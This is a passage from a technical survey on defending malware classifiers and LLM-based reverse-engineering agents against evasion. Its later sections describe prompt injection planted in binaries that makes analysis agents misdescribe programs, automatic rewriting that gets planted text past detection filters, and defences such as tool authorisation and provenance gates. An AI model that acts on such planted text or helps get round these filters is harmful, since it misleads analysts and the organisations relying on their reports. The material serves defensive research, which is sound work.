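Removing poisoned files from the training data doesn't make a classifier hard to evade. GAMMA and REPLICANT both worked against models trained on untampered data. To resist such attacks, a defender has to change what the model trains on, which features it uses or how it computes a verdict. Most of these changes reduce accuracy on ordinary files, increase computing time or do both.

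### Training on altered malware

Adversarial training adds altered malware, correctly labelled, to the training data. In its ideal form, the team looks for the model parameters *θ* that solve

min_θ average over (*x*, *y*) of [ max_{*x′* ∈ *A*(*x*)} *L*(*f*_θ(*x′*), *y*) ]

Here *x* is a file, *y* is its correct label, and *A*(*x*) contains every working variant an attacker could make of it. The loss *L* is large when the model is confidently wrong. The inner maximum selects the variant that misleads the model most, and the outer minimum adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on that variant.

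Nobody can search all the working variants of a program, so in practice defenders train the model on the worst variant that one particular attack finds. The model learns to resist that attack. Variants that only a different attack would find are missing from the training data, and the model may handle them as badly as before.

Li, Akil and Bertino (2026), in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, measured this gap using two attacks on a Windows detector that turns files into images and retrains every month. PGD (projected gradient descent) has full access to the network and shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the error. It doesn't produce a working program, so its results are a theoretical worst case. MalGuise has access only to the detector's score and edits the program itself, rerouting function calls through added code.

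| Training | PGD succeeds | MalGuise succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| No altered files | 100% | 13% |
| PGD variants | as little as 3% | no consistent improvement |
| MalGuise variants | 100% | 3–5% |

A stronger version of the same attack could also undo much of the benefit. When PGD made changes four times as large as those in training, it succeeded 70% of the time against the best detector trained on small changes. Training on the larger changes reduced the success rate to 9%.

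The image-based detector in EXE-Bench failed against even the weakest attacks, so the 13% for MalGuise is no reason to trust such detectors in general. Li and colleagues also ran attacks only on malware that all nine versions of their detector had caught, which excluded the borderline files that are easiest to hide.

Making MalGuise variants of only the newest malware increased the time for each monthly update from 0.24 to 0.76 hours and hardly affected the detection of unaltered malware. Altering the older malware as well reduced MalGuise's success rate from 5% to 3%, but each update then took 18.4 hours, and the detection rate for unaltered malware fell by 32–44%.

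McFadden and colleagues attribute the better results of training on REPLICANT to a wider mix of attacks. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* reports that training on correctly labelled evasive samples reduced evasion on both data sets it used. Adversarial training doesn't always reduce accuracy on unaltered files. *RoMA* (2025), which applies it to a model that attributes malware, reports better results both on those files and under attack.

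Simple defences can help when a large system depends on one weak part. According to *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025), Gmail's malware classifier relied partly on a single neural network that an attacker could mislead by changing a few bytes. Fairly simple defences made the network 75% more robust, even against an attacker who trained extra models in exactly the same way.

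### Features that attackers can't easily lower

Adversarial training keeps the classifier's existing features, including those that anyone can change by appending data to a file. Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, argue that the defence should start with the features, and they chose 40 that are hard to change without the malware's source code. Some record signs of tampering, such as a missing digital signature. Others are counts that are easy for an attacker to raise but hard to lower, such as the number of sections or imported functions.

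Counts like these suit a monotone model, whose score never falls when a feature rises. Let *z* be a malicious program, *φ*(*z*) its list of features, *t* any change the attacker can make, *f* the model's score and *τ* the threshold for flagging a file. The defence needs two conditions:

1. No available change lowers any feature, so *φ*(*t*(*z*)) ≥ *φ*(*z*) in every position.
2. The model is monotone, so *f*(*v*) ≥ *f*(*u*) whenever *v* ≥ *u* in every position.

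If the model flags *z*, then *f*(*φ*(*t*(*z*))) ≥ *f*(*φ*(*z*)) ≥ *τ*, so it also flags the altered program *t*(*z*). This guarantee holds however much material the attacker adds, whereas most others cover only changes up to a limited size.

Many common features break the first condition. If 300 of a file's 1,000 bytes are zeros, the share of zeros is 30%. Appending 2,000 non-zero bytes lowers the share to 10%, even though the file still contains all 300 zeros. EMBER's features include many such proportions, so a monotone model that uses them has no guarantee.

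Gimenez and colleagues tested six models on both feature sets. They took 200 malicious files that each model had detected and ran eight attacks on every file for up to a minute each. In the table, "resisted" is the share of files that the model still detected after every attack. AUC is the probability that the model scores a random malicious file higher than a random benign one, so guessing would give 50%.

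| Model | Resisted, EMBER | Resisted, 40 features | AUC, EMBER | AUC, 40 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 0% | 93.5% | 88.6% | 83.7% |
| Random forest | 81.0% | 98.5% | 96.2% | 94.6% |
| Boosted trees | 75.0% | 99.0% | 97.5% | 92.3% |
| Monotone boosted trees | 73.5% | 100% | 92.7% | 76.2% |
| Neural network | 82.0% | 100% | 91.6% | 89.9% |
| Monotone neural network | 71.5% | 100% | 87.4% | 69.0% |

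The choice of features greatly affects the robustness of the nearest-neighbour model, which gives a file the label of the most similar files in its training data. The attacks got every file past it when it used EMBER's features, but it resisted 93.5% of the time when it used the 40 features. The random forest also became much more robust with them and lost only 1.6 points of AUC.

Monotonicity added little to the measured robustness on the 40 features, because the ordinary models already resisted nearly every attack. It provided a guarantee but greatly reduced AUC. The guarantee also holds only if the attacker cannot lower the counts. An ordinary packer might lower them without the source code, because a packed file's import table often lists little more than what the loader needs.

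Choosing features by hand takes expertise, so Gimenez and colleagues also designed ERDALT, which learns suitable features from examples of attacks. For each altered file, it records the change in its features as a vector, *δ* = *φ*(*t*(*z*)) − *φ*(*z*). If an attacker swaps one function for an equivalent one, the first function's count falls by 1 and the second's rises by 1, so neither count is safe to use alone, but their sum stays the same.

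ERDALT looks for such combinations by training a linear layer *W* so that *Wδ* ≥ 0 for every recorded change *δ*. A monotone network then computes the score from *W*'s output. The vectors of successive changes add up, and a sum of non-negative terms can't be negative, so no sequence of recorded changes can lower the score. The guarantee holds only if the training examples include every kind of change an attacker could make, and if each change has the same effect on the features of every program.

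After learning from 1,033 altered files, ERDALT reached an AUC of 93.0% on EMBER's features and resisted the attacks on 96.0% of files. Gimenez and colleagues did better on both measures with a simpler method. They dropped every feature that any of the recorded attacks had lowered and trained a random forest on the rest, which reached an AUC of 95.2% and resisted every attack. Adversarial training kept the AUC at 97.6% and resisted the attacks about 95% of the time.

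All three methods were trained with the same attack software used to test them, so a new kind of change could evade them more often. The AUC also covers every possible threshold, so a model with a good AUC may still detect little malware at a false positive rate analysts can accept.

### A monotone model for Android apps

Monotone detectors have usually been much less accurate than other detectors, because they can't count anything as evidence that a file is benign. One earlier design lost about 13% of its detection rate. *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) presents MalSets, a model that reduces this loss.

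Their approach, multiple-instance learning, treats each app as a bag of items and calls the bag malicious if at least one item is. The items are strings that describe the app's permissions, function calls and web addresses. MalSets works in four steps:

1. A general text encoder turns each string into a vector. Strings that first appeared after training therefore still count, which matters because 85% of the distinct strings in the test period were new.
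2. A small network converts each vector into 200 numbers.
3. For each of the 200 positions, max pooling keeps only the highest value from any string in the app.
4. The last layer multiplies these values by weights that are never negative, and adds them up.

Let *S* be the app's strings, *o* the strings an attacker adds and *f* the score. Adding strings to a set can't lower a maximum taken over it, and no weight is negative, so *f*(*S* ∪ *o*) ≥ *f*(*S*).

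MalConv also uses max pooling, but its last layers can count a strong response as evidence that the file is benign, so added bytes can lower the file's score. Herzog and colleagues found the same weakness when they gave MalSets an ordinary last layer.

They trained the detectors on apps from 2021, updated them monthly with 400 new labels, and reported results for July 2022 to December 2024. The attacks could add up to 100 pieces of benign code to each app. The table gives the success rate of the strongest attack, in which the attacker had full access to the model. The last column shows the results when the attacker altered all the malware and the altered apps also entered the monthly updates.

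| Detector | F1, no attack | Attack success | F1, all malware altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalSets | 38.4% | 0% | 38.4% |
| Same design, ordinary last layer | 48.1% | 96.5% | 36.7% |
| DRMD, the best earlier detector | 43.6% | 100% | 32.3% |
| Monotone boosted trees | 23.9% | 0% | 23.9% |

None of the five attacks evaded MalSets. This follows from the proof, so the experiment mainly confirms that the software does what the design requires. Surprisingly, MalSets is also far more accurate than the older monotone model, but its monotone last layer still lowers its F1 by a fifth when nobody attacks. MalSets came out ahead only when the attacker altered every malicious app, which most malware authors don't bother to do.

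Some of the loss in accuracy is unavoidable. If a benign app contains every string that a malicious one contains, a monotone model must give the benign app at least as high a score. This problem affected 32% of the malware when the model used a fixed list of 10,000 strings, but only 3% when it used all the strings.

The guarantee ends when the attacker removes or hides something. For example, a monotone model might add 2 points for each of three suspicious functions and flag any file that scores at least 5. A file that imports all three functions scores 6, and adding material can't lower that score. If the malware's author packs the program so that only one function is visible, the score falls to 2 and the model doesn't flag the file. The model is still monotone, but the attacker has broken the condition on the features. Herzog and colleagues leave removal and obfuscation out of their threat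 model, and warn that a monotone model doesn't prevent poisoning.

A small implementation mistake can also void the guarantee. If a network with non-negative weights has separate outputs for "malicious" and "benign", and its verdict depends on the difference between them, added material can raise the benign output faster than the malicious one. Gibert, Le and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-Based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing*, report that the organisers of an evasion contest supplied a model with this fault. A buyer should therefore check that the final score is monotone, not only that the weights are non-negative.

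### Voting over copies with missing bytes

Defenders can't choose which features a byte-level model uses from a list, but they can make it depend less on any particular byte. Smoothing does this by running the model on many incomplete copies of the file and taking a vote. If the winning margin is large enough, no small change to the file can reverse the result, and the software can issue a robustness certificate for that file.

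Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023), in *RS-Del*, delete each byte with probability *p*, independently of the others. If an attacker alters *r* bytes, a copy can differ from what it would have been only if at least one altered byte survives. All *r* disappear with probability *p*^r, so the share of malicious votes, *μ*, can fall by at most 1 − *p*^r. The malicious side keeps at least half the vote as long as

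*μ* − (1 − *p*^r) ≥ 1/2, which means *r* ≤ log(3/2 − *μ*) / log *p*

Huang and colleagues prove that the same limit holds when the attacker inserts or deletes bytes. With *p* = 0.995, a unanimous vote guarantees that changing up to 138 bytes cannot alter the verdict, and a 90% vote guarantees this for up to 101 bytes. The software must estimate *μ* from a sample of copies, so the certificate holds only with a high stated probability.

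At this setting, the model uses about one byte in 200. Its accuracy was 96.5%, compared with 98.9% for plain MalConv, and the median certificate covered 137 bytes, or about 0.06% of the file. Deleting 99.9% of the bytes raised the median to 688 but cut accuracy to 83.7%. On a second data set, accuracy fell from 98.9% to 86.9%, and the median certificate covered only 68 bytes.

Each certificate takes on the order of a thousand runs of the model, which is a lot for triage. A fixed deletion rate also leaves only about 50 bytes of a 10-kilobyte file. A variable rate, as in *AdaptDel* (2025), could reduce this problem.

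Edits within the 128-byte limit can defeat many existing checks. When Huang and colleagues ran a standard collection of signature rules, 83% of the matches depended on fewer than 128 bytes each. Smoothing also made some larger attacks harder, though it guarantees nothing against them. Four of the six attacks, most of which made far more changes than the certificate covers, succeeded least often against the smoothed model.

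### Voting over chunks

Attackers usually put their additions in one place, so Gibert and colleagues divide the file into chunks instead of deleting random bytes. They train the model on single chunks, then classify a new file by a vote over the model's predictions for each chunk.

Suppose a file's 100 chunks produce 70 malicious votes and 30 benign ones. In the worst case, every chunk an attacker changes turns a malicious vote into a benign one, so changing *k* chunks leaves 70 − *k* malicious votes against 30 + *k* benign ones. The malicious votes therefore keep their majority if the attacker changes at most 19 chunks. Changing 20 could produce a tie, which Gibert and colleagues count as malicious, but another product might not.

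To turn chunks into bytes, consider an attacker who overwrites *p* bytes in a row in a file with chunks of *c* bytes. They touch the most chunks by starting on the last byte of one. The other *p* − 1 bytes then reach at most ⌈(*p* − 1)/*c*⌉ further chunks, where the brackets mean rounding up, so the total is at most

⌈(*p* − 1)/*c*⌉ + 1

With 512-byte chunks and a limit of 19, *p* − 1 can be as large as 18 × 512 = 9,216. The guarantee therefore covers overwrites of up to 9,217 bytes, about 18% of this file.

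That is far more than random deletion can certify, but only because the bytes are next to each other. The guarantee does not cover an attacker who changes just 21 bytes, one in each of 21 chunks.

Insertions need a different defence because they move everything after them. One extra byte at the start of a file shifts every chunk boundary, so all the votes could change. Gibert and colleagues prevent this by padding the headers and each section with zeros to a multiple of the chunk size. Material that an attacker adds between sections then occupies separate chunks, and the original chunks' votes don't change. In the example, 39 new benign votes would still leave a majority of 70 to 69. An insertion in the middle of a section still shifts the rest of that section, so even a small one can change many votes.

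In their tests, MalConv with 512-byte chunks classified 93.5% of files correctly with a guarantee that overwriting a tenth of the file would not change the result. The figure was 94.9% for an insertion of the same size. The guarantee disappears when the attacker can overwrite half the file or double its length. Accuracy on ordinary test files was 96.1%, down from 97.0% without the defence. The accuracy of another network, AvastConv, fell further, from 98.4% to 86.9% on one of two test sets.

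Chunk voting also did well against a real attack that added 10,000 optimised bytes: its detection rate fell only from 96.8% to 95.8%. The rate for plain MalConv fell from 94.2% to 85.0%, and the rate for the version with random deletion fell from 97.8% to 73.8%. But the test files were no larger than a megabyte, and GAMMA can add several megabytes, which helps explain the poor results of chunk voting in EXE-Bench.

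An attacker can also defeat a majority vote without attacking the model, by hiding a small malicious component in a large legitimate program. Most chunks are then benign and outvote the malicious ones. An analyst can still use the individual votes to find the few chunks that the model classified as malicious.

### Why certificates say little about rewritten programs

Both kinds of certificate are based on the number of bytes changed, which is a poor measure of an attacker's effort because recompiling a program takes one command and can change most of its machine code. A limit of 137 bytes is about 0.05% of a file the size of the LOTUSLITE specimen. A state team that rebuilds its tools from source will exceed that limit, and so will a criminal with an AI agent that can rewrite code. A certificate also shows only that changes within the limit won't alter the model's verdict, which may be wrong.

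In *Towards Certified Malware Detection*, Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2026) tried to extend certificates to metamorphic malware, which rewrites its instructions in each new copy but still does the same work. They applied smoothing to EMBER's 2,381 features instead of the file's bytes. Their software divides the features into groups of about 50, sets some groups to zero and adds random noise to some of the others. It does this 50 times, has a boosted-tree model classify each version, and takes a vote over the results.

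When Giri and colleagues rewrote malware with a public metamorphic tool, the ordinary trees still detected 99.80% of it and the smoothed trees 99.86%. The rewriting barely changed the features, so the smoothing had almost nothing to defend against. The results differed substantially only when the researchers added artificial noise to the features of the rewritten files. With noise in 40% of the groups, the ordinary trees detected 84.1% and the smoothed trees 99.6%. However, the smoothed trees had been trained on similar noise, and the researchers didn't build programs with the noisy feature values.

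The certificate is also weaker than it sounds. It guarantees the verdict as long as the feature vector moves less than a distance

*R* = *σ* Φ⁻¹(*q*)

where *σ* is the amount of noise, *q* is a cautious estimate of the winning side's share of the vote, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. In the paper's example, 90 votes out of 100 and *σ* = 0.3 give a radius of about 0.23. Unless the software rescales the features, adding one import or string can change a count by 1, which is already too far.

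The formula comes from a proof about adding normally distributed noise to every input feature. Giri and colleagues add this noise to only some features and set others to zero, so the proof doesn't cover their method. Their result is evidence that the model tolerates noisy features, but it doesn't establish a guarantee against metamorphic malware.

### Simplifying code before comparing it

Attackers who target code-similarity models routinely rewrite code. A defender can remove some of the resulting differences before the model computes a vector. For example, a program can set a register to zero by copying a zero into it or by XORing the register with itself. Preprocessing software can convert both instructions to the same form if no later instruction depends on a side effect of one of them.

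*ReGraph* (2025) translates machine code into a compiler's intermediate language, which doesn't depend on the type of processor. It then optimises the code as far as the compiler can, so two copies of a function compiled at different optimisation levels end up more alike. *ORCAS* (2025) uses Ghidra's intermediate language, standardises the values and memory locations in it, and builds a graph designed to withstand obfuscation.

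*Behavioral Containment* (2026) describes rules for matching source code to decompiled code. The rules keep the names of library functions, which a program needs to run, and replace every call to an internal function with the same generic call. In one example, this made the source and compiled versions of a function easier to compare, but they still differed greatly. The source version had two paths with 3 and 68 operations, while the compiled version had three with 2, 77 and 120. Each discarded detail can also make unrelated functions look more alike, so a tester should check for false matches.

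These methods were designed mainly to handle differences that compilers and common obfuscators introduce. An optimiser can delete an attacker's filler only if it can prove that the filler has no effect. It might remove some of the instructions that Kelpie adds, but most of PELICAN's triggers contribute to the program's computation, so it would probably keep them.

*TraceLift* (2026) takes a recording of a running program and keeps the instructions that contribute to the result. For 11 of the 12 kinds of cipher, hash and similar code tested, it reduced the versions compiled at the two highest optimisation levels to the same number of core instructions. The method can't simplify code that didn't run during the recording, which in malware may be the most important part.

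How a tool prepares code can affect its robustness as much as its neural network does. *Fool Me If You Can* (Uhm, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested six similarity models on 9,565 altered programs. BinShot, which doesn't use the control-flow graph, was vulnerable to a simple reordering of code blocks, while Gemini and Genius, which do use it, were less affected. Some models also have a strict size limit. SAFE takes at most 512 instructions, so any code after that in a long function can't affect the match. The most successful impersonation attack worked every time, even though it added fewer than 15 instructions on average.

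### Training similarity models on transformed code

Developers can add obfuscated functions to the compiled versions they already train on, and Kwon and Koo's results suggest that even a fairly small number helps. But no one seems to have published a measurement of how much this training protects a similarity model from an attack like Kelpie.

The choice of training examples probably affects which attacks the model resists. Training that only moves altered copies closer to their originals teaches the model to resist hiding. To resist impersonation, the model also needs training that moves disguised functions away from the harmless functions they imitate. As with malware classifiers, a new kind of disguise may still work.

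*Trex* (2020) trains a model on short recordings of code as it runs, so that the model learns roughly what instructions do. The model can then compare functions without running them. Kelpie still fooled Trex more than half the time.

### Checking the best matches

A more reliable defence is to use the model only to find candidates, then check whether the best ones behave like the function being matched. *A Semantics-Based Hybrid Approach on Binary Code Similarity Comparison* (2019) describes an early version that runs one function, emulates the others and compares signatures of their behaviour. *PEM* (2023) runs functions on a fixed set of random inputs and flips some branches to reach more code. It compares the values that functions read or write through shared memory and I/O, because compilers rarely change these.

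Running code on sample inputs can miss rare behaviour. For example, a disguised function might behave like a harmless one except when it receives one particular 32-bit command. A million random inputs would have about a 0.02% chance of including that command.

Symbolic comparison can find it without guessing. The software treats the input as an unknown, follows each path through both functions, and records the condition for taking the path and the output it produces. For a path from each function, with conditions *C*₁ and *C*₂ and outputs *y*₁ and *y*₂, a solver looks for an input *x* such that

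*C*₁(*x*) and *C*₂(*x*) are both true, and *y*₁(*x*) ≠ *y*₂(*x*)

*Revisiting Re-executability* (2026) describes a method for checking decompiled code. When the software finds an input on which the two programs appear to differ, it runs both on that input to confirm the difference. If it compares every path and finds no difference, it reports "No diff". If it runs out of time or memory first, it reports "Partial no diff". An analyst should treat "Partial no diff" as unfinished, because an attacker can add branches to make the check run out of time.

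The number of paths doubles with each independent branch, so thirty branches give more than a billion. *No More Translation at Runtime* (2026) avoids the problem by checking only snippets without branches. *Fast, Fine-Grained Equivalence Checking for Neural Decompilers* (2025) stopped symbolic execution after 10,000 instructions and proposed a faster comparison based on how instructions depend on each other. Calls to the operating system add to the difficulty because the analysis software has to model what each call does.

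Because the check takes so many resources, a team can run it only on a short list of candidates. It can expose a function disguised as a match, but it can't recover a real match that an attacker has kept off the list. Requiring identical behaviour would also reject many useful matches, since a new version of a backdoor's command decoder may behave slightly differently from the old one.

The check is most valuable before an analyst skips a function as harmless library code, because the function should behave identically to its library match and a wrong match could hide the malicious part of the program. If the check fails or doesn't finish, the analyst keeps the function on the list of code to examine.

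### Matching defences to adversaries

Most teams should first remove the features that are easiest to manipulate, then retrain on a varied set of altered files. Both measures work with existing classifiers, and tests by Gimenez and colleagues suggest that the loss of accuracy can be small. A monotone model is better used alongside an ordinary classifier than in place of one, because it misses more malware under normal conditions. None of these defences reliably stops a state team that rewrites its program, so organisations also need evidence from other stages of the analysis.

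| Defence | Copier of known tricks | Patient criminal | State team | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Strong if the training data includes the trick | Useful until the criminal finds a new kind of change | Weak | Regular retraining, often some accuracy |
| Features that are hard to change | Strong | Good against added material, weaker against packing | Weak, since the team can edit the source code | Expert work, some accuracy |
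| Monotone model | Guaranteed against additions | Guaranteed against additions, but not against hiding or removal | The same guarantee, easily avoided by rewriting | About a fifth of F1 in the best Android model |
| Random deletion | Guaranteed against edits of roughly 100 bytes | Some help beyond the guarantee | Very weak | About a thousand model runs per certificate |
| Voting over chunks | Good against small blocks of added data | Fails against very large or scattered changes | Very weak | 1–12 points of accuracy in tests |
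| Simplifying code before comparison | Good against simple filler and reordering | Partial | Weak against newly written code | Processing time, possible false matches |
| Training similarity models on transformed code | Probably good against familiar tools | Unmeasured | Unmeasured | More training data and computing |
| Checking matches by behaviour | Exposes false matches | Exposes false matches if the check finishes | The same, but can't find a function missing from the list | Too slow for more than a short list |

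## Hardening language-model analysis

A team usually rents its language model, so it can't retrain it as it could its own classifier. It can still control what text reaches the model, what the model may do and which of its statements end up in the report. The ALIBI experiments showed that warnings in the prompt help only partly, so the stronger defences work outside the model.

### Filtering planted text

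A first step is to look for planted text in the tools' output before the model reads it. Crawford and McClure (2026), in *Investigating Detection and Obfuscation of Prompt Injection Attacks Against Software Reverse Engineering*, tested this on 20 small programs, each containing text that made an agent with access to Ghidra describe a different program. Their filter uses a small language model to turn a tool's output into a vector, from which a neural network estimates the probability of an attack.

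The filter flagged all 20 programs when it checked the list of strings in each file, but only 15 of the 24 functions that contained planted text when it checked the decompiled code. The agent also reads decompiled code, so a filter that checks only the string list leaves part of the agent's input unchecked.

The researchers then used an automatic search, guided by the filter's scores, to rewrite the planted text. When the filter checked decompiled code, for 13 of the 20 programs the search found text that passed the filter and still misled the agent. When the filter checked only string lists, the search succeeded for all 20. This attacker had full access to the filter and to the agent's model, so one without that access would probably do worse.

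Little is known about how often the filter raises false alarms. The scores that Crawford and McClure report for a separate test are consistent with a set of 41 texts, in which the filter caught all five attacks and wrongly flagged one of the 36 clean texts. That sample is small, but at that rate an agent that reads 500 clean functions would trigger about 14 false alarms.

Fetterman at Cisco Talos holds that readable text is always detectable in principle. These results don't refute that view, but a filter can process a sentence without flagging it as hostile. False product descriptions like ALIBI's are even harder to filter out.

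Filters are still worth having against attackers who copy known tricks, such as FRUITSHELL's comment. When a filter finds a match, Crawford and McClure suggest stopping before anything reaches the model, but some attackers want that to happen. It's better to withhold the matching passage from the model, record where it was, and move the file up the analysts' queue, because ordinary programs rarely address an AI reader.

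### Correct data in the wrong role

Some planted text will get past any filter. Santos-Grueiro's work, from July 2026, therefore concentrates on what the system does with the text afterwards. A tool may extract a string perfectly correctly, and the system may then give that string a role it hasn't earned. Santos-Grueiro calls this step promotion, and tests for three kinds:

- The string becomes an instruction. It suggests that network checks are unnecessary, and the agent skips them.
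- It becomes proof. It names a password-stealing feature, and the report states that the program steals passwords.
- It becomes trusted memory. The agent notes a guess about the malware family, and a later session treats the guess as confirmed.

The same string is harmless as long as the system treats it only as an observation. RARE-Bench, the set of test programs, therefore doesn't count an attack as successful if the model only quotes the text or mentions it as a possibility.

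RARE-Guard, the matching defence, has four controls outside the model, which work alongside a change in how the model sees the sample:

| Control | Rule |
|---|---|
| Data-only display | The prompt presents the sample's content as data, separate from the analyst's instructions |
| Tool authorisation | Ordinary software decides whether each action that the model proposes may run |
| Support gate | A claim needs evidence of a kind that could prove it |
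| Provenance gate | Evidence from one origin counts once |
| State gate | A stored claim keeps its status until new evidence changes it |

### Permission to act

The main test of the first two controls used 20 programs and two models, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, for a total of 40 cases. When the prompt mixed the sample's text with everything else, the models proposed the planted unsafe action in 35 of 40 adversarial cases and in none of the 40 clean ones. Data-only display reduced the number of unsafe proposals to 15. Tool authorisation denied all 15 and allowed the matching request in all 40 cases where it came from the analyst.

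Under this control, the model can't run anything itself. It submits a request that gives the tool's name, the arguments, the purpose and the records that prompted it. Software checks the request against a list of permitted tools, the analyst's permissions and resource limits. It rejects shell commands, and any file paths or network addresses that came from the sample. No language model takes part in this decision, so persuasive text can't affect it. Planted text can still influence which permitted check the model requests next, and so waste time.

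The 15 denials follow directly from the rule, so they provide little evidence of how the software would handle an action that is permitted but unwise. Permitting an action also doesn't ensure good analysis, since the models completed the task in only eight of the 40 cases with an analyst's request.

An earlier and larger experiment, covering 30 programs, four models and 11,520 calls, suggests that changes to the prompt and output format achieve much less. Without protection, the models promoted the planted target in 38 of 480 cases. A package of stricter instructions, structured display, removal of suspicious text and a final checker reduced this to 28. The checker contributed nothing. In 25 of the 28 cases it checked something other than the false claim, and in the other three it did not check the relevant field. Before buying an assistant with a "validation step", it is therefore useful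 to know which statements that step checks.

OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* gives developers similar advice about authorisation. It tells them to review each proposed tool call before it runs, send ambiguous or high-risk calls to a person, and block the action if the review isn't available.

### One string, three tools

A model's evidence is harder to control than its actions, because an analyst wants it to draw conclusions from the file. Suppose a harmless program contains one planted string naming a password-stealing feature. The program refers to the string but has no such feature. Three tools report on it: Ghidra, the disassembler radare2 (through the r2pipe interface) and angr, which analyses possible paths through code.

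| Record | Tool | Finding | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | radare2 | Code refers to the string | The string's address |
| 2 | Ghidra | A decompiled function uses the string | The string's address |
| 3 | angr | The program can reach code that uses the string | The string's address |

Imagine a rule that accepts references from reachable code as evidence and requires two pieces of evidence for a capability. For a given claim, let *Q* be the set of records that qualify and *o*(*r*) the origin of record *r*. The two gates then test

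support gate: |*Q*| ≥ 2  provenance gate: |{*o*(*r*) : *r* ∈ *Q*}| ≥ 2

*Q* contains three records, so the support gate accepts the claim that the program steals passwords. All three share one origin, so the provenance gate marks the claim as insufficiently supported. If a sandbox log then recorded the program opening the browser's password store, that event would be a second origin and the claim would pass.

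Santos-Grueiro ran both gates on the same 40 draft reports containing such claims. The support gate accepted 23 false claims, and the provenance gate accepted none. Both gates accepted all 40 true claims in a separate set of drafts. To check the cause, Santos-Grueiro gave every record its own invented origin, and the two gates then made the same decision in all 384 comparisons.

The effect was larger with real tool output. For 16 more programs, the same two models wrote drafts from the combined records of Ghidra, r2pipe and angr. The support gate accepted the false claim in all 32 cases, while the provenance gate accepted it in none. Both gates kept all 32 true claims.

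In half of those programs, the three records pointed to different places in the file but derived from one earlier record. Grouping by place alone did not reject any of these 16 false claims, so the software had to trace the records back to their shared source. Grouping is therefore only as reliable as the record of where each finding came from. An attacker might also plant the same false statement in two unrelated places, which the gate would count as two origins even though one person wrote both.

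Using a single tool avoids the false corroboration but can lose true findings. On eight of the programs, no single tool's records were enough for the false claim to be accepted. The true claim passed in all 16 cases with Ghidra, nine with r2pipe and five with angr. Ghidra alone did as well here as all three tools with grouping, but an analyst who relies on it has no second source when its decompiler fails on a protected program.

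Other mistakes remain. In the combined test, both gates accepted the false claim in six of 32 clean cases and four of 32 cases with harmless additions. Across a wider set of 320 outputs in the earlier test, the share that completed the task and handled the claim properly rose from 41% to 48%.

### Notes and final reports

A gate protects the report only if the report has to follow its decisions. In the combined test, the model's free-text answer repeated the false claim in all 32 cases, whatever the gate had decided. Santos-Grueiro then had ordinary software write the report instead, using only claims the gate had processed and giving each one's status. All 864 reports matched the gate's decisions.

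Notes need the same treatment. RARE-Guard stores each claim with its status, its evidence and a mark that the content came from an untrusted sample, and retrieving the claim doesn't change any of these. In 16 trials the stored claims kept their status, but neither model tried to upgrade one without new evidence, so the trials don't show how well the state gate would block such an attempt.

Zeltser suggests a simpler approach, hiding earlier reports from the agent and, for a fresh look, starting a new session with only the findings it should consider. This prevents the agent from copying mistakes in the hidden reports, but also from benefiting from the work in them.

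It is uncertain how much of this carries over to real malware. All the programs were small, harmless and written for the test, and they ran on Linux. The two main experiments used only two models, and the agents could use a short list of tools for at most two turns, rather than planning their own open-ended investigations. In one part of the combined test, the planted request reached the models in all 32 sessions, but neither model acted on it, so the authorisation software had nothing to deny. The gates also check only the claims in a report, so if the agent never opens the malicious function, there may be no false claim to reject.

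### From claims to a verdict

RARE-Guard decides which claims stand, but someone or something still has to decide whether the file is malicious. In MARS, Choi tested a fixed formula for this. The model lists claims, each with a category and a severity from 1 to 5, and the software adds up

*S* = Σ *w*(category) × *m*(severity)

For example, a claim that the program restarts itself after a reboot has weight 2.0. At severity 4 the multiplier is 1.25, so the claim adds 2.5 points. A network address has weight 1.0 and adds 1 point at severity 3, which brings the total to 3.5. With the thresholds that Choi set for the model GLM-5.2, a file that scores below 3.025 is benign and one that scores 6.05 or more is malicious, so this file is suspicious.

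Signs that a file is legitimate, such as a known publisher, have a weight of −1.5. If planted text causes the model to add one such claim at severity 3, the total falls to 2.0 and the file is classified as benign. Monotone classifiers avoid this weakness. A defender could remove the negative weight, or apply it only when ordinary software has verified a digital signature. Choi's benign-looking additions had no clear average effect on the formula's detection rate, but Choi didn't adapt them to exploit the formula.

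Asking directly for a verdict was more accurate than using the formula for all six models, by 3.7 to 20.9 percentage points. When Choi removed telltale indicators from the evidence, the detection rate fell by 29.2 points with the formula and 10.0 with direct verdicts. Direct verdicts were also more consistent across repeated runs about whether to raise an alert; a fixed formula can't give stable results if the model lists different claims each time.

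Its advantage is that a team can review old decisions. Choi recalculated 9,456 stored verdicts exactly, including 2,366 from two models that the provider had since withdrawn. Applying a different formula to the same claims changed about half the labels without any new model calls. A team that finds attackers exploiting one category of claim could rescore its whole archive this way. For five of the six models, listing claims cost an estimated 1.2 to 1.4 times as much as a direct verdict, which seems reasonable for adding an audit trail.

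The tested formula counted every claim, whether or not the evidence supported it. MARS's default settings give unproven claims less weight and drop unsupported ones, but Choi didn't measure the accuracy of that version. No one seems to have published a test of a scoring formula behind a provenance gate either, although the two would fit together naturally.

### Isolating the agent

An open-ended agent needs limits that hold even if planted text takes control of it. Zeltser advises running the agent inside the isolated lab where the malware runs. The lab should allow only the connections the agent needs, such as the one to the AI provider, and the team should save a clean copy of each machine. The agent should ask for approval before it uploads a file, installs a tool or runs the sample. A time limit keeps the agent from repeating a failed approach for hours.

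The connection to the model provider carries parts of the sample out of the lab, so the team has to choose a provider its clients would accept, or a local model. People who approve dozens of routine requests a day will probably stop reading them. Automatic authorisation can handle the routine requests and leave people to review the few that could do damage. The lab also shouldn't contain passwords or customer files that the analysis doesn't need, because a hijacked agent can misuse anything it can access.

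Multi-agent systems need particular care. Santos-Grueiro cites work by Chang and colleagues in which planted text made GPT-4o run an attacker's code in 2–4% of attempts with a single agent and 72–80% in a multi-agent system. Those tests didn't involve reverse engineering, but the finding probably applies there too, so an agent that reads only other agents' summaries needs the same limits as the one that reads the malware sample.

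Isolation protects the organisation's computers. A perfectly isolated agent can still write that a backdoor is harmless.

### When the model refuses

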